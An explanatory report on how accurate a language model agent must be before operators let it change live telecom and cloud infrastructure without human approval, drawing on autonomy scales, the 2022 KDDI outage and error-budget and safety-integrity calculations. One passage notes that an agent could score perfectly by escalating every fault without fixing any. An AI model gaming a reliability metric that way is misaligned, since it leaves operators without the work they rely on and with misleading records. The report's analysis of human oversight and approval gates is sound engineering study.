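# How reliable must a language model be before it may run live infrastructure unsupervised?

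## What does it mean for a language model to act alone in live infrastructure?

Large language models are programs, trained on text, that can answer questions, write code and operate other software once engineers connect them to it. Phone companies, cloud providers and similar operators now use them to help run production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that people depend on. Some only explain an alarm to the engineer on duty. Others restart servers or redirect traffic, and for certain faults nobody reviews the change before it takes effect. Whether a model is reliable enough for that depends on what the operator allows it to do and on how reliability is measured.

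Engineers call a language model an agent when it is connected to tools that let it query systems and change them over several steps. Software was acting on networks without human approval long before language models existed, and *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, distinguishes this older automation from autonomy. Automation generally follows rules and works properly only in circumstances its designers foresaw, while autonomy is "adaptive but less predictable". An engineer can read a script that restarts a crashed server and know beforehand what it will do. Reading a language model doesn't reveal what it will do, so an operator has to measure how often it is right.

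### One fault, from alarm to check

Suppose a bad software update reaches one node in the core of a mobile network and calls in the surrounding region begin to fail. ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a specification written by the mobile standards body 3GPP, divides the response into tasks.

One fault can set off many alarms, so a person or a system first has to collect them, add performance and configuration data, and filter out the redundant ones. The next step is diagnosis, which means recognising that there is a fault, narrowing down its type and the equipment it affects, and finding the root cause, which here is the update. Then comes the remedy, and the options in the specification include resetting hardware or software, switching to backup hardware, and rolling back to a backup version of the software. A remedy is a mitigation if it restores service, whether or not it repairs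 the underlying defect.

3GPP has good reason to treat choosing a remedy as a separate task, completed before anyone carries out the change. Rolling back the update would probably fix the fault, but it might also cut off the calls that still work. Switching to the backup node is quicker, but it won't help if the backup received the same update the night before.

Someone then has to check whether the mitigation worked. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google's agent AI Operator makes this check. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running.) After each mitigation, the agent waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its permitted limits, it escalates the case to a person, along with the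 history of its investigation.

A model can take a person's place at any of these steps except physical repair. If a board or cable fails and there is no spare to switch to, a technician has to replace it, and 3GPP leaves such work out of its scale. But the evidence that models do these steps well is uneven. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 records on network and IT operations and finds comparatively strong evidence for retrieving information and for diagnosis with tools, but much less complete evidence for changing configurations and for running the whole loop.

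### Reading, proposing and executing

Bilal and colleagues describe an agent's authority by the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a required approval. The distinction between reading and writing matters most. A model that reads logs and draws the wrong conclusion can mislead an engineer and waste time during an outage, but it doesn't change the network. If it also has write access, it can act on that conclusion and cause a second fault.

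Google has one system that is read-only, AI Alert, and another that may act, AI Operator. AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs and records of recent changes, and attaches what it finds.

Changing a system involves two steps, drafting the change and applying it. A model may write the exact commands for a rollback but be unable to run them. An operator can therefore choose between two arrangements. In supervised assistance, the model diagnoses or proposes, and a person approves or carries out every change. In unsupervised execution, the model's change takes effect without a person approving it first.

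A language model agent acts unsupervised when nobody has to approve its actions beforehand. If an engineer approves a rollback first, the agent is supervised even though it runs the commands itself, but if it runs them and just notifies the engineer, it is unsupervised. Google's engineers have a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress, but an agent working under that button is still unsupervised because it doesn't need approval before it acts. Other software may also test an unsupervised agent's proposed actions and block them. Permission to act alone applies to a class of actions rather than to the model as a whole. AI Operator, for example, needs a person's consent for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents.

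### Two scales of autonomy

Google grades its systems from L0 to L4 according to who performs each part of the work.

| Google level | Investigates | Approves the change | Carries it out | Directs a multi-step response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 Manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 Assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 Partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
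| L3 High | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 Full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

An L2 system needs human approval before it acts. An L3 system can take bounded actions without approval in well-defined scenarios, but people still handle anything novel. An L4 system would handle incidents that no playbook covers, planning a sequence of actions, watching the effects and trying alternatives until the service is stable. Papapanagiotou and colleagues ask for "high precision and reliability" for the step to L3 but give no number. The lower levels are useful too. In controlled comparisons at Google, showing engineers a suggested cause (L1) cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent.

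The telecom industry rates network autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, has one version, and 3GPP has another that assigns each kind of task to people, the system, or both.

| Telecom level (3GPP) | Execution | Analysis | Decision | Translating goals into instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People |
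| 1 Assisted | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Preliminary | System | Both | People | People |
| 3 Intermediate | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 Advanced | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System |

Through level 2, people make every decision, and from level 4 the system makes them. Sources differ on level 3. Under the 3GPP text, the system may choose and carry out the remedy for certain faults at level 3, following rules that people have set, so only the remaining faults still require prior approval. *Autonomous networks*, a TM Forum report (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), places the start of autonomous decision-making at level 4 and says that at level 3 machines assist with decisions but "still rely on human oversight". Because an operator that reports level 3 may or may not let software change its network without approval, one has to find out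 whether it does and for which faults.

The two scales also differ in the order in which work passes from people to software. On Google's scale, software investigates first and acts only later. On the telecom scale, it starts by executing instructions, at level 1, while people still do the analysis. The telecom order fits conventional scripts, which can carry out a command but cannot work out why calls are failing. Language models are better suited to that diagnosis, so an operator that adds one to a network with automated execution already has most of a closed loop.

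Webb and Bushaus placed most operators between levels 2 and 3 at the end of 2024, although more than 60 had pledged to work towards level 4. In their survey, about a third of respondents thought generative AI was either too immature for network operations or unsuitable for the critical parts. An IBM report found that 6 percent of operators run highly autonomous networks and projected that 22 percent would be at level 4 within three years. Neither scale's table includes an error rate. The levels are based on who does the work, so a system can be at a high level and still perform badly.

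### Accuracy, availability and failure on demand

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right on a stated set of tasks, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. An agent that handles 200 faults in a year and gets 190 right has an accuracy of 95 percent and an error rate of 5 percent.

That figure means little unless the reader knows which answers counted as correct. Google's nightly tests score a mitigation as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll back counts as wrong. A more lenient grader would give the same agent a higher accuracy. Accuracy in diagnosing a problem also does not establish accuracy in choosing a remedy.

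Availability is the share of time during which a service works, and engineers quote it in "nines". Three nines, or 99.9 percent, allow about 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year, an allowance known as the error budget. Four nines allow 53 minutes, and five nines a little over 5 minutes. An agent's accuracy does not determine the availability of the service. The agent in the example above made ten errors and was 95 percent accurate. If each error caused five minutes of downtime, the total would be 50 minutes and the service would still reach four nines. If nine caused no downtime and the tenth took the service down for a day, availability would fall to about 99.7 percent, below three nines.

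Safety engineers also use the probability of failure on demand, which applies to protective functions that sit idle until something goes wrong. An emergency valve with a probability of 0.01 fails to close, on average, once in every hundred times that it should. An agent with 99 percent accuracy has the same error rate, but it would fail more often because it is needed more often. The valve is needed perhaps once in ten years, so it would fail once in a thousand years, while the agent, which handles 200 faults a year, would err twice a year. A valve that stays open leaves an existing danger in place, whereas an agent can also create a new one by acting on healthy equipment.

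### The Japanese outage of July 2022

One wrong change to live infrastructure can affect many people. In *AICOM*, a paper on configuring 5G networks with language models, Veronese, Zhang and colleagues cite an example from TM Forum in which a single misconfiguration caused an 86-hour outage for 39 million subscribers in Japan. The outage did happen, at KDDI, one of the country's large mobile operators, but both numbers need correcting.

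The 86 hours run from 1:35 a.m. on 2 July 2022 to 3:36 p.m. on 5 July, when, according to Reuters' *Japan's KDDI* (2022), the company had confirmed that all services were fully operational. The 39 million figure is an early upper estimate of 39.15 million lines, reported in Jiji Press' *KDDI通信障害、全面復旧 発生から86時間、最大規模* (2022). KDDI lowered it later that month. According to Jiji Press' *KDDI障害、3091万人に影響 過去最大規模、報告書提出* (2022), the company's report to the government gave a disruption of 61 hours and 25 minutes and a total of at least 30.91 million users, about 23.16 million for voice and at least 7.75 million for data. That total may count customers who lost both services twice. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Administrative Guidance to KDDI Corporation and Okinawa Cellular Telephone Company* (2022) gives the same duration and the same voice and data counts, which are the figures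 to use.

KDDI's staff were doing maintenance on one of a pair of core routers at the company's Tama network centre, with no language model involved. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *電気通信事故検証会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2022), the minutes of the official accident review, they followed an incorrect procedure document, and as a result half of the signals between the voice exchanges and the national network failed. Phones have to register their location before they can make or receive calls. When the registrations failed, phones and network equipment kept resending them.

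KDDI's *The July 2 Communication Failure and Our Response* (2022) describes how the exchanges at Tama then became congested. Exchanges across the country shared the load, so the congestion spread to the other sites and then to the subscriber database they all consult. BTW Media, citing KDDI, reports that the original routing fault lasted roughly fifteen minutes, but restoring the old setting did not end the outage. Limiting traffic did not clear the congestion either, and the company finally disconnected 6 of its 18 exchanges, which had kept sending excess signals. It had no procedure for recovering from this kind of congestion.

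The ministry found that the failure hindered emergency calls for about two and a half days. KDDI's list of affected services includes cash machines outside banks, bus fare cards, parcel tracking, water meters and weather data. Euronews (2022) also reported trouble with the internet-connected functions of Toyota, Mazda and Subaru cars.

An accuracy score would count KDDI's wrong router setting as one error, the same as a needless restart that nobody noticed. But it caused as much downtime as a service with 99.999% availability is allowed in about 700 years. An agent with permission to change that router's routes would have had the same power as the maintenance crew. Human approval did not guarantee safety either, since KDDI listed its process for approving such work among the causes. But the long recovery is also a reason to want machines that respond faster. ETSI lists preventing signalling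 storms, which are floods of control messages like the one in this outage, among the scenarios that would benefit from autonomy.

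## Where does the figure of 95 percent come from?

In April 2025 China Mobile, which has about a billion mobile subscribers, assessed how autonomously it repairs its radio network and rated itself above 95 percent on nine performance measures. A branch of its competitor China Telecom has set 95 percent as a target for its network models. Neither company explains why the number should be 95 rather than 90 or 99, or presents it as the threshold for letting a model act without approval.

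### China Mobile's nine figures

China Mobile (2025) rated itself on eight capabilities, from setting goals for fault management to carrying out repairs. It gave itself the top mark for seven of them and a total of 3.83, just short of level 4. Its evidence for each mark was a short description, often with a percentage.

Four of the nine figures concern one technique, neighbour-cell compensation. When a radio site goes down, software adjusts the power and beams of the surrounding cells to cover part of the gap.

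| Step | What China Mobile puts at over 95 percent | Type of measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Accuracy in predicting that a base station will go out of service | Prediction |
| Impact analysis | Accuracy in judging how a fault affects service | Diagnosis |
| Location across domains | Accuracy in tracing a fault to the radio, power or transmission equipment | Diagnosis |
| Location within a device | Accuracy in finding the root cause inside the equipment | Diagnosis |
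| Finding a remedy | Share of cases for which neighbour-cell compensation offers a solution | Coverage |
| Choosing a remedy | Accuracy of the compensation solution | Decision |
| Remote repair | Success rate of resets of boards and base stations | Execution |
| Compensation | Share of solutions that software implements automatically | Automation |
| Compensation | Success rate of automatic implementation | Execution |

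Only the two execution figures measure whether a change worked, and China Mobile doesn't define success for either. It might count a base station that restarts on command but still carries no calls as a success. The figure for remote repair also covers only "specified alarms", presumably the ones a reset is likely to fix. The figures for remedies in general are lower. The system can offer a remedy for 90 percent of the 5G alarms that lead to a work order, and over 90 percent of those remedies are valid.

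Few of the nine figures can apply to a language model. China Mobile says it uses "large" models to predict cell outages and trace faults across domains, but it finds root causes inside a device with the manufacturer's decision tree, a fixed sequence of tests. It calculates neighbour-cell compensation with an optimisation algorithm.

China Mobile also leaves out the number of cases behind each percentage. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* reports that engineers in Hangzhou alone close more than 8,000 radio fault tickets a month, across about 20,000 sites. If software handled 8,000 tickets and got just over 95 percent right, it would make nearly 400 errors a month. At 99.5 percent it would make 40, and China Mobile could describe either result as over 95 percent.

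For predictions, the choice of denominator can make the figure almost meaningless. Suppose that 100 of Hangzhou's 20,000 sites will fail next week. A program that always predicts "no failure" would be right for 19,900 of them, making it 99.5 percent accurate even though it finds none of the failures. China Mobile doesn't say whether it counted only the outages that its model predicted, which would be a much harder test.

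According to *FaulT-Bench* (2026), developers tested their troubleshooting agents, including systems in use at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba, only on incidents with a real fault. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a healthy network, although such false alarms are a major operating cost.

China Mobile also doesn't give a test period or separate minor errors from serious ones. A failed reset may leave a cell out of service until a technician arrives. Bad compensation settings could do more damage. China Mobile mentions the risks of opening new coverage holes and of adjusting the cells endlessly, and says its algorithm avoids both. Without a breakdown by severity, readers can't tell which kind of error makes up the remaining 5 percent.

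### What TM Forum asks for

China Mobile was answering a questionnaire from TM Forum. TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0*, which covers the radio access network (RAN), gives each question four options, from A (most autonomous) to D (least). For carrying out a repair, option A means the system can execute instructions automatically, and option B means people use the system to execute them. A system that often executed the wrong instruction could still earn an A. The radio questionnaire sets no accuracy figure for any of the eight capabilities, so China Mobile supplied the nine figures on its own initiative.

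TM Forum sets numbers for the core network, the central part that registers phones and connects calls. To earn an A for diagnosis, a system must cover at least 95 percent of live faults without human intervention, with an average monthly accuracy above 90 percent. A B requires 80 percent coverage and the same accuracy. The 95 percent therefore measures how many faults the software attempts to diagnose, and an operator can move from B to A without making the software any more accurate. If accuracy is counted only over the faults covered, a system that just meets both requirements for an A diagnoses about 86 percent of all faults correctly.

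In its separate assessment of the core network in Guangdong province, China Mobile (2025) reported that it met both requirements. It gave the test period for locating faults, 1 to 31 December, but again not the number of cases. The system can carry out repairs in 28 scenarios, but a person must still confirm an emergency repair before it starts, and China Mobile gave itself a B for that reason. It plans to remove manual intervention and reach level 4 in 2027. In the radio network, its software already resets base stations automatically for certain alarms. This difference is consistent with the risks, since a bad reset affects one site, while a fault in the core can spread across a country, as it did at KDDI.

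Another reason not to let a model act on the basis of these diagnosis figures is that an accurate diagnosis does not ensure a correct fix. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tested language models on faulty network configurations and found that they rarely fixed a network completely and frequently broke something that had been working. Better diagnosis was only moderately correlated with better repair.

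Operators can also reach level 4 on a TM Forum questionnaire without giving any accuracy figure. In separate documents, both titled *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire Evidence* (2025), China Telecom Jiangsu and China Mobile Henan gave themselves all As and a score of 4 for managing faults in their IP networks. The Henan company gave itself As for handling protocol faults even though it had no tickets for such faults and so had no example to show.

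Comparisons between operators often use scores like these. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* compares 45 results from 2024 to 2026, all self-assessed. TM Forum reviews some assessments. In its *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe, the reviewer lowered the company's score for radio faults from 3.41 to 3.23. The reviewer asked for proof that certain capabilities existed, such as impact analysis using a learning model rather than fixed rules, but did not ask how often the system was wrong.

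Globe, unlike China Mobile, reported a denominator of 63,054 faults between January and October 2025. Its figure of over 95 percent is the share of those faults that fell into four categories it selected (95.61 percent), so it measures something different from China Mobile's figure. Globe then documented one type of fault from each category. These four types made up about 87 percent of all the faults, though one of them, expired security keys, had not occurred.

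TM Forum regards accuracy as important for autonomy. Its *ANL4 deployment at scale is limited until it can be trusted* describes a project with the operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and names lack of confidence in AI decisions as one of the main barriers to level 4. The project promises decisions of "high accuracy" but gives no figure.

### China Telecom's target

The clearest use of 95 percent as a goal for language models comes from China Telecom's Jiangsu branch. The branch contributed a use case to *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its system monitors more than 100,000 network nodes. Small models check for anomalies, and a large language model, trained partly on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, plans how to locate and handle faults.

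The branch wants to improve the accuracy of its configuration audits, its anomaly detection, and its agent's decisions "by over 95%". Taken literally, this is impossible for anomaly detection, because ITU lists it as already more than 90 percent accurate and a 95 percent increase would take it far beyond 100 percent. One of the system's requirements is that training data should raise model accuracy "to over 95%", which is almost certainly the intended meaning throughout.

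The results so far are lower. In production, the system finds 94 percent of abnormal configurations (its recall), and 85 percent of the configurations it flags are abnormal (its precision). The same list of benefits contains two more figures of 95 percent, but neither is a model's accuracy. One is the share of device configurations that comply with the company's standards, which has risen to over 95 percent, and the other is a reduction in the time needed to locate a fault. The branch marks its data, code and pilot deployments as "Not Available", so outsiders can't check these figures.

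Under China Telecom's proposal, a person must confirm any step where a wrong operation could cause a major outage, such as loading a configuration onto a key device, before execution. ITU gives the purpose as ensuring "100% accuracy". Human approval is thus meant to raise accuracy from the model's target of 95 percent to 100 percent at execution, though approval did not prevent the KDDI outage.

### Possible origins of the number

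To derive an accuracy threshold, an operator would have to decide how much harm it can tolerate and calculate an error rate from that. None of the documents from China Mobile, China Telecom, Globe, ITU or TM Forum contains such a calculation. A supplier may have done one for a contract or an internal acceptance test, but no published example has turned up.

Research on network agents doesn't supply the figure either. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that telecom lacks standardised benchmarks, so there is no common test on which 95 percent could be the pass mark. Bilal and colleagues' conditions for higher levels of autonomy mainly concern safeguards around the model: the evidence it must produce, the checks its actions must pass, gradual rollout, rollback and audit. They say that as autonomy increases, engineering effort shifts from the quality of the answers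 towards these safeguards.

The 95 percent figure is most likely a round-number target rather than a measured result. Real measurements tend to vary, as China Telecom's 94 and 85 percent do, but China Mobile reports the same minimum for a prediction model, a decision tree and a command to restart a base station. Such different tools are unlikely to perform equally well, so China Mobile probably had one target and reported that each tool had passed it. TM Forum's requirements for the core network, at 80, 90 and 95 percent, also look like round steps on a scale. The evidence is circumstantial, but this explanation fits the documents better than the alternatives do.

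The figure might instead reflect the accuracy of earlier automation. China Mobile's assessment provides some support for this, since the manufacturer's decision tree already locates faults with over 95 percent accuracy. An operator would have little reason to replace it with a language model that did worse. But China Mobile doesn't say that the decision tree set the standard for its other tools, and China Telecom's target for anomaly detection looks more like the next step up from its present 90 percent. Even if older software did set the standard, a language model with the same accuracy would be less predictable.

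The figure may also come partly from statistics, where 95 percent is the usual confidence level for reporting results. People who have seen it in scientific papers may find it a natural dividing line between reliable and unreliable. But there is no sign in the operators' documents that they took it directly from statistics. The documents contain no confidence intervals or significance tests, and most don't even give the number of cases. The statistical convention would also be a poor source for a threshold, because it concerns how much uncertainty a test leaves, not how many errors a phone network can withstand.

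### Four meanings of 95 percent

Much of the confusion comes from using one number for several quantities. Suppose an agent receives 2,000 fault tickets in a month, handles 1,900 without human help, and passes the other 100 to engineers. It has automated 95 percent of cases, which is close to what TM Forum measures when it asks for 95 percent coverage. The figure would be the same if the agent had handled all 1,900 tickets incorrectly.

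If the agent in fact gets 1,805 of the 1,900 right, its average accuracy is also 95 percent. It has made 95 errors and correctly resolved only about 90 percent of the tickets that came in. The average doesn't show which tickets it got wrong. The agent might be right about nearly every failed fan and wrong about most routing faults.

A model can also attach a confidence to a single answer, such as a 95 percent probability that last night's update caused the fault. An engineer can rely on that number only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 answers it gives with that confidence are right. An overconfident model might report 95 percent every time and be right 70 times out of 100. Operators sometimes want to hand a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off such as 95 percent. Choosing that cut-off is a separate decision from setting a minimum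 average accuracy.

A statistical confidence level describes a method of testing. Suppose engineers check a random sample of 200 of the agent's decisions and find that 190 are right. The measured accuracy is 95 percent, but the true accuracy may be higher or lower, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 97 percent. If the engineers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the agent's true accuracy. A larger sample would narrow the interval without changing the confidence level. Engineers could also report a 95 percent confidence interval for an agent that is right only 60 percent of the time.

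## How is a tolerable error rate worked out?

An operator that has decided how much harm it will accept can turn that limit into an error rate in three established ways. Teams that run online services start from the downtime they allow themselves. Decision theorists compare the benefit of a right action with the harm of a wrong one. Safety engineers start from how often they can allow a dangerous event to happen and work backwards. Depending on the method and the operator's numbers, the same agent might be acceptable even if it is right less than half the time, or only if it is wrong no more than once in a hundred million actions.

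### Spending an error budget

A service with an availability target of 99.9 percent may be down for 526 minutes a year. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unsupervised actions a year, and each wrong one takes the whole service down for 10 minutes. At 95 percent accuracy it makes 50 mistakes and causes 500 minutes of downtime, just within the limit. With a target of 99.999 percent, the limit is 5.3 minutes, and the same agent would cause about 95 times that much downtime.

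The general rule is that the number of actions, multiplied by the error rate and by the downtime per error, must not exceed the allowance. Rearranged, it gives the threshold:

largest tolerable error rate = allowed downtime ÷ (number of actions × downtime per error)

| Actions a year | Downtime per wrong action | Accuracy needed for 99.9% availability | For 99.99% | For 99.999% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
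| 100 | 10 minutes | 47.4% | 94.7% | 99.47% |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 94.7% | 99.47% | 99.947% |
| 10,000 | 10 minutes | 99.47% | 99.947% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 99.12% | 99.91% | 99.991% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 99.96% | 99.996% | 99.9996% |

The top left figure would allow an agent that is wrong more often than right. Nobody would want such an agent, but an error budget only limits harm and doesn't measure usefulness.

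The bottom row has a different problem. At 99.96 percent accuracy the agent makes one mistake about every 2.7 years, and each mistake uses up 2.7 years' allowance in a single day. So the service meets its target on average over the long run, but misses it in every year that contains a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the agent may use the whole budget. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering, notes that network outages and data centre failures also count against this budget. If an operator sets aside a fifth of the 526 minutes for its agent, the accuracy needed in the original example rises from 94.7 to about 99 percent.

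An agent whose true accuracy is 95 percent will average 50 mistakes a year, which is within the budget of 52, but the number will vary by chance. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will exceed the budget in roughly one year out of three. It would need an accuracy of about 95.8 percent to stay within the budget in 19 years out of 20. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because one misleading alarm could prompt the same wrong action at hundreds of sites on the same night.

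The assumption that makes the most difference is that every mistake takes down the whole service. Google usually measures availability by the share of requests that succeed, so a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims for 99.99 percent may fail 250 of them. Suppose each of the agent's 50 mistakes affects only 1 percent of users for 10 minutes. The total loss then equals 5 minutes of full outage, so an agent whose downtime was 95 times what a 99.999 percent target allows now meets that target. Limiting each mistake to 1 percent of users reduces the loss as much as making 99 percent fewer mistakes, and is probably easier.

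This way of counting treats all requests as equal, which Google admits they are not. A failed sign-up matters more than a failed check for new email in the background. The difference is much greater on a phone network, where a failed emergency call matters far more than a failed call to voicemail, yet both count the same.

The availability target is a commercial judgment. At Google, product managers set it after considering what users expect, what competitors offer and how much revenue depends on the service. In one of the company's examples, a service earns $1 million and its engineers want to raise availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The improvement is worth 0.09 percent of revenue, or $900, so they should make it only if it costs less than that. It may well cost more, because each step up in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

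Google also uses the budget to decide when developers may release new versions of their software. When it runs out, releases stop until reliability improves. Similarly, once an agent's mistakes have used up its share of the budget, an operator could withdraw its permission to act for the rest of the quarter. That would limit the damage from many small errors, but it would come too late to prevent one very large one.

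An error budget also counts the outages the agent causes but not the ones it shortens. If each of the 950 right actions ended an outage just one minute sooner than an engineer could have, the agent would prevent 950 minutes of downtime and cause 500. Judging whether that trade is worthwhile requires an expected-cost calculation.

### Comparing the gain with the harm

Let B be the benefit of a right action and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with leaving the fault alone. An agent with accuracy p gains B in a share p of cases and loses C in the rest, so on average acting pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

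p > C ÷ (B + C)

| Harm of a wrong action, relative to the gain from a right one | Break-even accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

A threshold of 95 percent is therefore right when a mistake does 19 times as much harm as a success does good. An operator that uses 95 percent for every kind of action assumes that this ratio holds for all of them, which is unlikely. Restarting a base station that has already failed can do little further damage, so a much lower accuracy would be enough. For a core router, 95 percent is too low. If a right action saves 20 minutes of outage and a wrong one causes an outage as long as KDDI's, which lasted 61 hours and 25 minutes, the harm is 184 times the gain and the break-even accuracy is 99.5 percent.

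An agent doesn't have to act on every case, though. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out a rule for machines that read printed characters. The machine should reject a character and leave it for a person whenever the expected loss from misreading it is greater than the loss from rejecting it. The same rule applies to an agent if p is the probability that this particular action is right, instead of the agent's average accuracy.

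An agent whose average accuracy is too low for it to act on every fault can still be useful if it acts only when it is likely enough to be right. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, with a gain of 1 for each right action and a loss of 19 for each wrong one. The agent is 98 percent likely to be right about each of 800 faults and 58 percent likely to be right about each of the other 200, so its average accuracy is 90 percent. If it acts on all of them, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong, for a net loss of 1,000. If it acts only where its chance of being right exceeds 95 percent, it gets 784 right and 16 wrong, for a net gain of 480.

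This works only if the agent can tell the two groups apart. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat that ability as a part of reliability separate from accuracy. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That is sensible as long as each handover carries some penalty. Otherwise an agent that escalated every fault would have a perfect record without fixing any of them.

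### When the alternative is a person

So far the alternative to acting has been to leave the fault alone. In practice an engineer would usually deal with it, more slowly, and would sometimes get it wrong as well. Suppose the engineer is right in a share q of cases, and that waiting for the engineer costs an amount D each time. The agent then does better than the engineer when

p > q − D ÷ (B + C)

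The agent can be less accurate than the engineer and still be the better choice, because it acts sooner. Suppose a right action saves 20 minutes of outage, a wrong one adds 380, and the engineer is right 99 percent of the time but takes 8 minutes longer than the agent. After subtracting that delay, the engineer saves an average of 8 minutes per fault. The agent needs to be right 97 percent of the time to match that, and at 95 percent it would do no better than taking no action.

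If the engineer is asleep and takes 20 minutes longer, the delay cancels the benefit of a correct fix. Once the occasional mistake is included, calling the engineer is slightly worse than leaving the fault alone, so the agent's threshold falls back to 95 percent. An operator could reasonably set different thresholds for day and night.

When mistakes do little harm, the engineer's speed matters much more. If a wrong restart adds only 10 minutes, the agent needs 33 percent accuracy to do better than taking no action, and 72 percent to do better than an engineer who takes 8 minutes longer. These results are sensitive to the engineer's assumed accuracy of 99 percent. How often people make mistakes in this kind of work is a separate question, as is whether they catch a model's mistakes.

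The formula's result is only as accurate as the values of B and C. Engineers can estimate B fairly well from past faults. C is harder to estimate because it is an average over every kind of mistake the agent might make, including kinds it hasn't made yet.

### Working back from a dangerous event

Safety engineers begin with the event they want to prevent. They decide how often they could tolerate it, estimate how often it would happen without protection, and divide the second rate by the first to find how much protection they need.

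Suppose an operator will accept one nationwide outage caused by its agent every 100 years. The agent takes 1,000 actions a year and gets 50 of them wrong, and one wrong action in 100 can spread across the country. Without protection, that means a nationwide outage every two years, so the operator has to make them 50 times rarer. It could do this with a separate check that blocks bad changes, provided the check misses no more than one dangerous change in 50, which is a probability of failure on demand of 0.02 or lower.

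The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides such probabilities into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61511, its counterpart for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, uses the same bands. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce them in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The table below also expresses the hourly rates as years of continuous operation.

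| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | The same rate in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 1,140 to 11,400 years |
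| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | One in 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The check in the example, at 1 in 50, falls in the SIL 1 band. Real requirements are often stricter. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A planned American air traffic control system had an availability goal of no more than 3 seconds of expected downtime a year, so one ten-minute outage would use up 200 years' allowance.

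### Why 95 percent accuracy does not earn a SIL

95 percent accuracy does not make an agent a SIL 1 system, even though a failure rate of 5 percent, or 1 in 20, falls in the SIL 1 band.

The first column of figures applies only to functions that are called on no more than once a year, a limit set by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. Above that, the hourly rates apply. An agent that makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 actions a year makes one about every 175 hours. If every mistake is dangerous, that is about 570 times too often for SIL 1. If only one in 100 is dangerous, the rate is still almost six times too high.

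A SIL also covers how engineers build and maintain a system. HSE lists requirements for tolerating faults, detecting them automatically, and managing the system from specification to later modifications. The equipment maker ABB tells its customers that demonstrating a SIL is "far more than a quantitative exercise". This is because some failures come from design mistakes, and IEC (2003) concedes in IEC 61511 that engineers can assess many of those only qualitatively.

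Specialists disagree about whether software can have a failure rate at all. IEC 61508 allows statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C rules out converting its software levels into failure rates. Daniels and Tudor agree with the aviation standard, arguing that software doesn't wear out and that its chance of success is not the same on every run. They describe a program that works perfectly 65,535 times and then is certain to fail on the next run because a counter overflows.

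Littlewood argues that probability is the right way to describe a program's failures because nobody knows when an input that triggers one will next turn up, even though he accepts that the program will always fail on that input. His argument seems stronger for a language model agent, which meets varied faults and may also answer the same question differently on two occasions. But Daniels and Tudor's warning about extending the number still applies, because an error rate measured on last year's faults, with last year's version of the model, may not hold this year.

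### The limit on credit for ordinary control systems

Most industrial plants have a basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, flows and pressures in their normal range, and a separate safety system, which shuts the plant down if control fails. Engineers usually build only the safety system to the standard IEC 61511, but the standard lets them count the control system as protection too, up to a fixed limit. Under the 2003 edition, the risk reduction they claim for it must be a factor "below 10". The limit in the 2016 edition is less than or equal to 10, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis, whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on a committee that develops the standard. Engineers may therefore assume that the control system works at most nine times out of ten.

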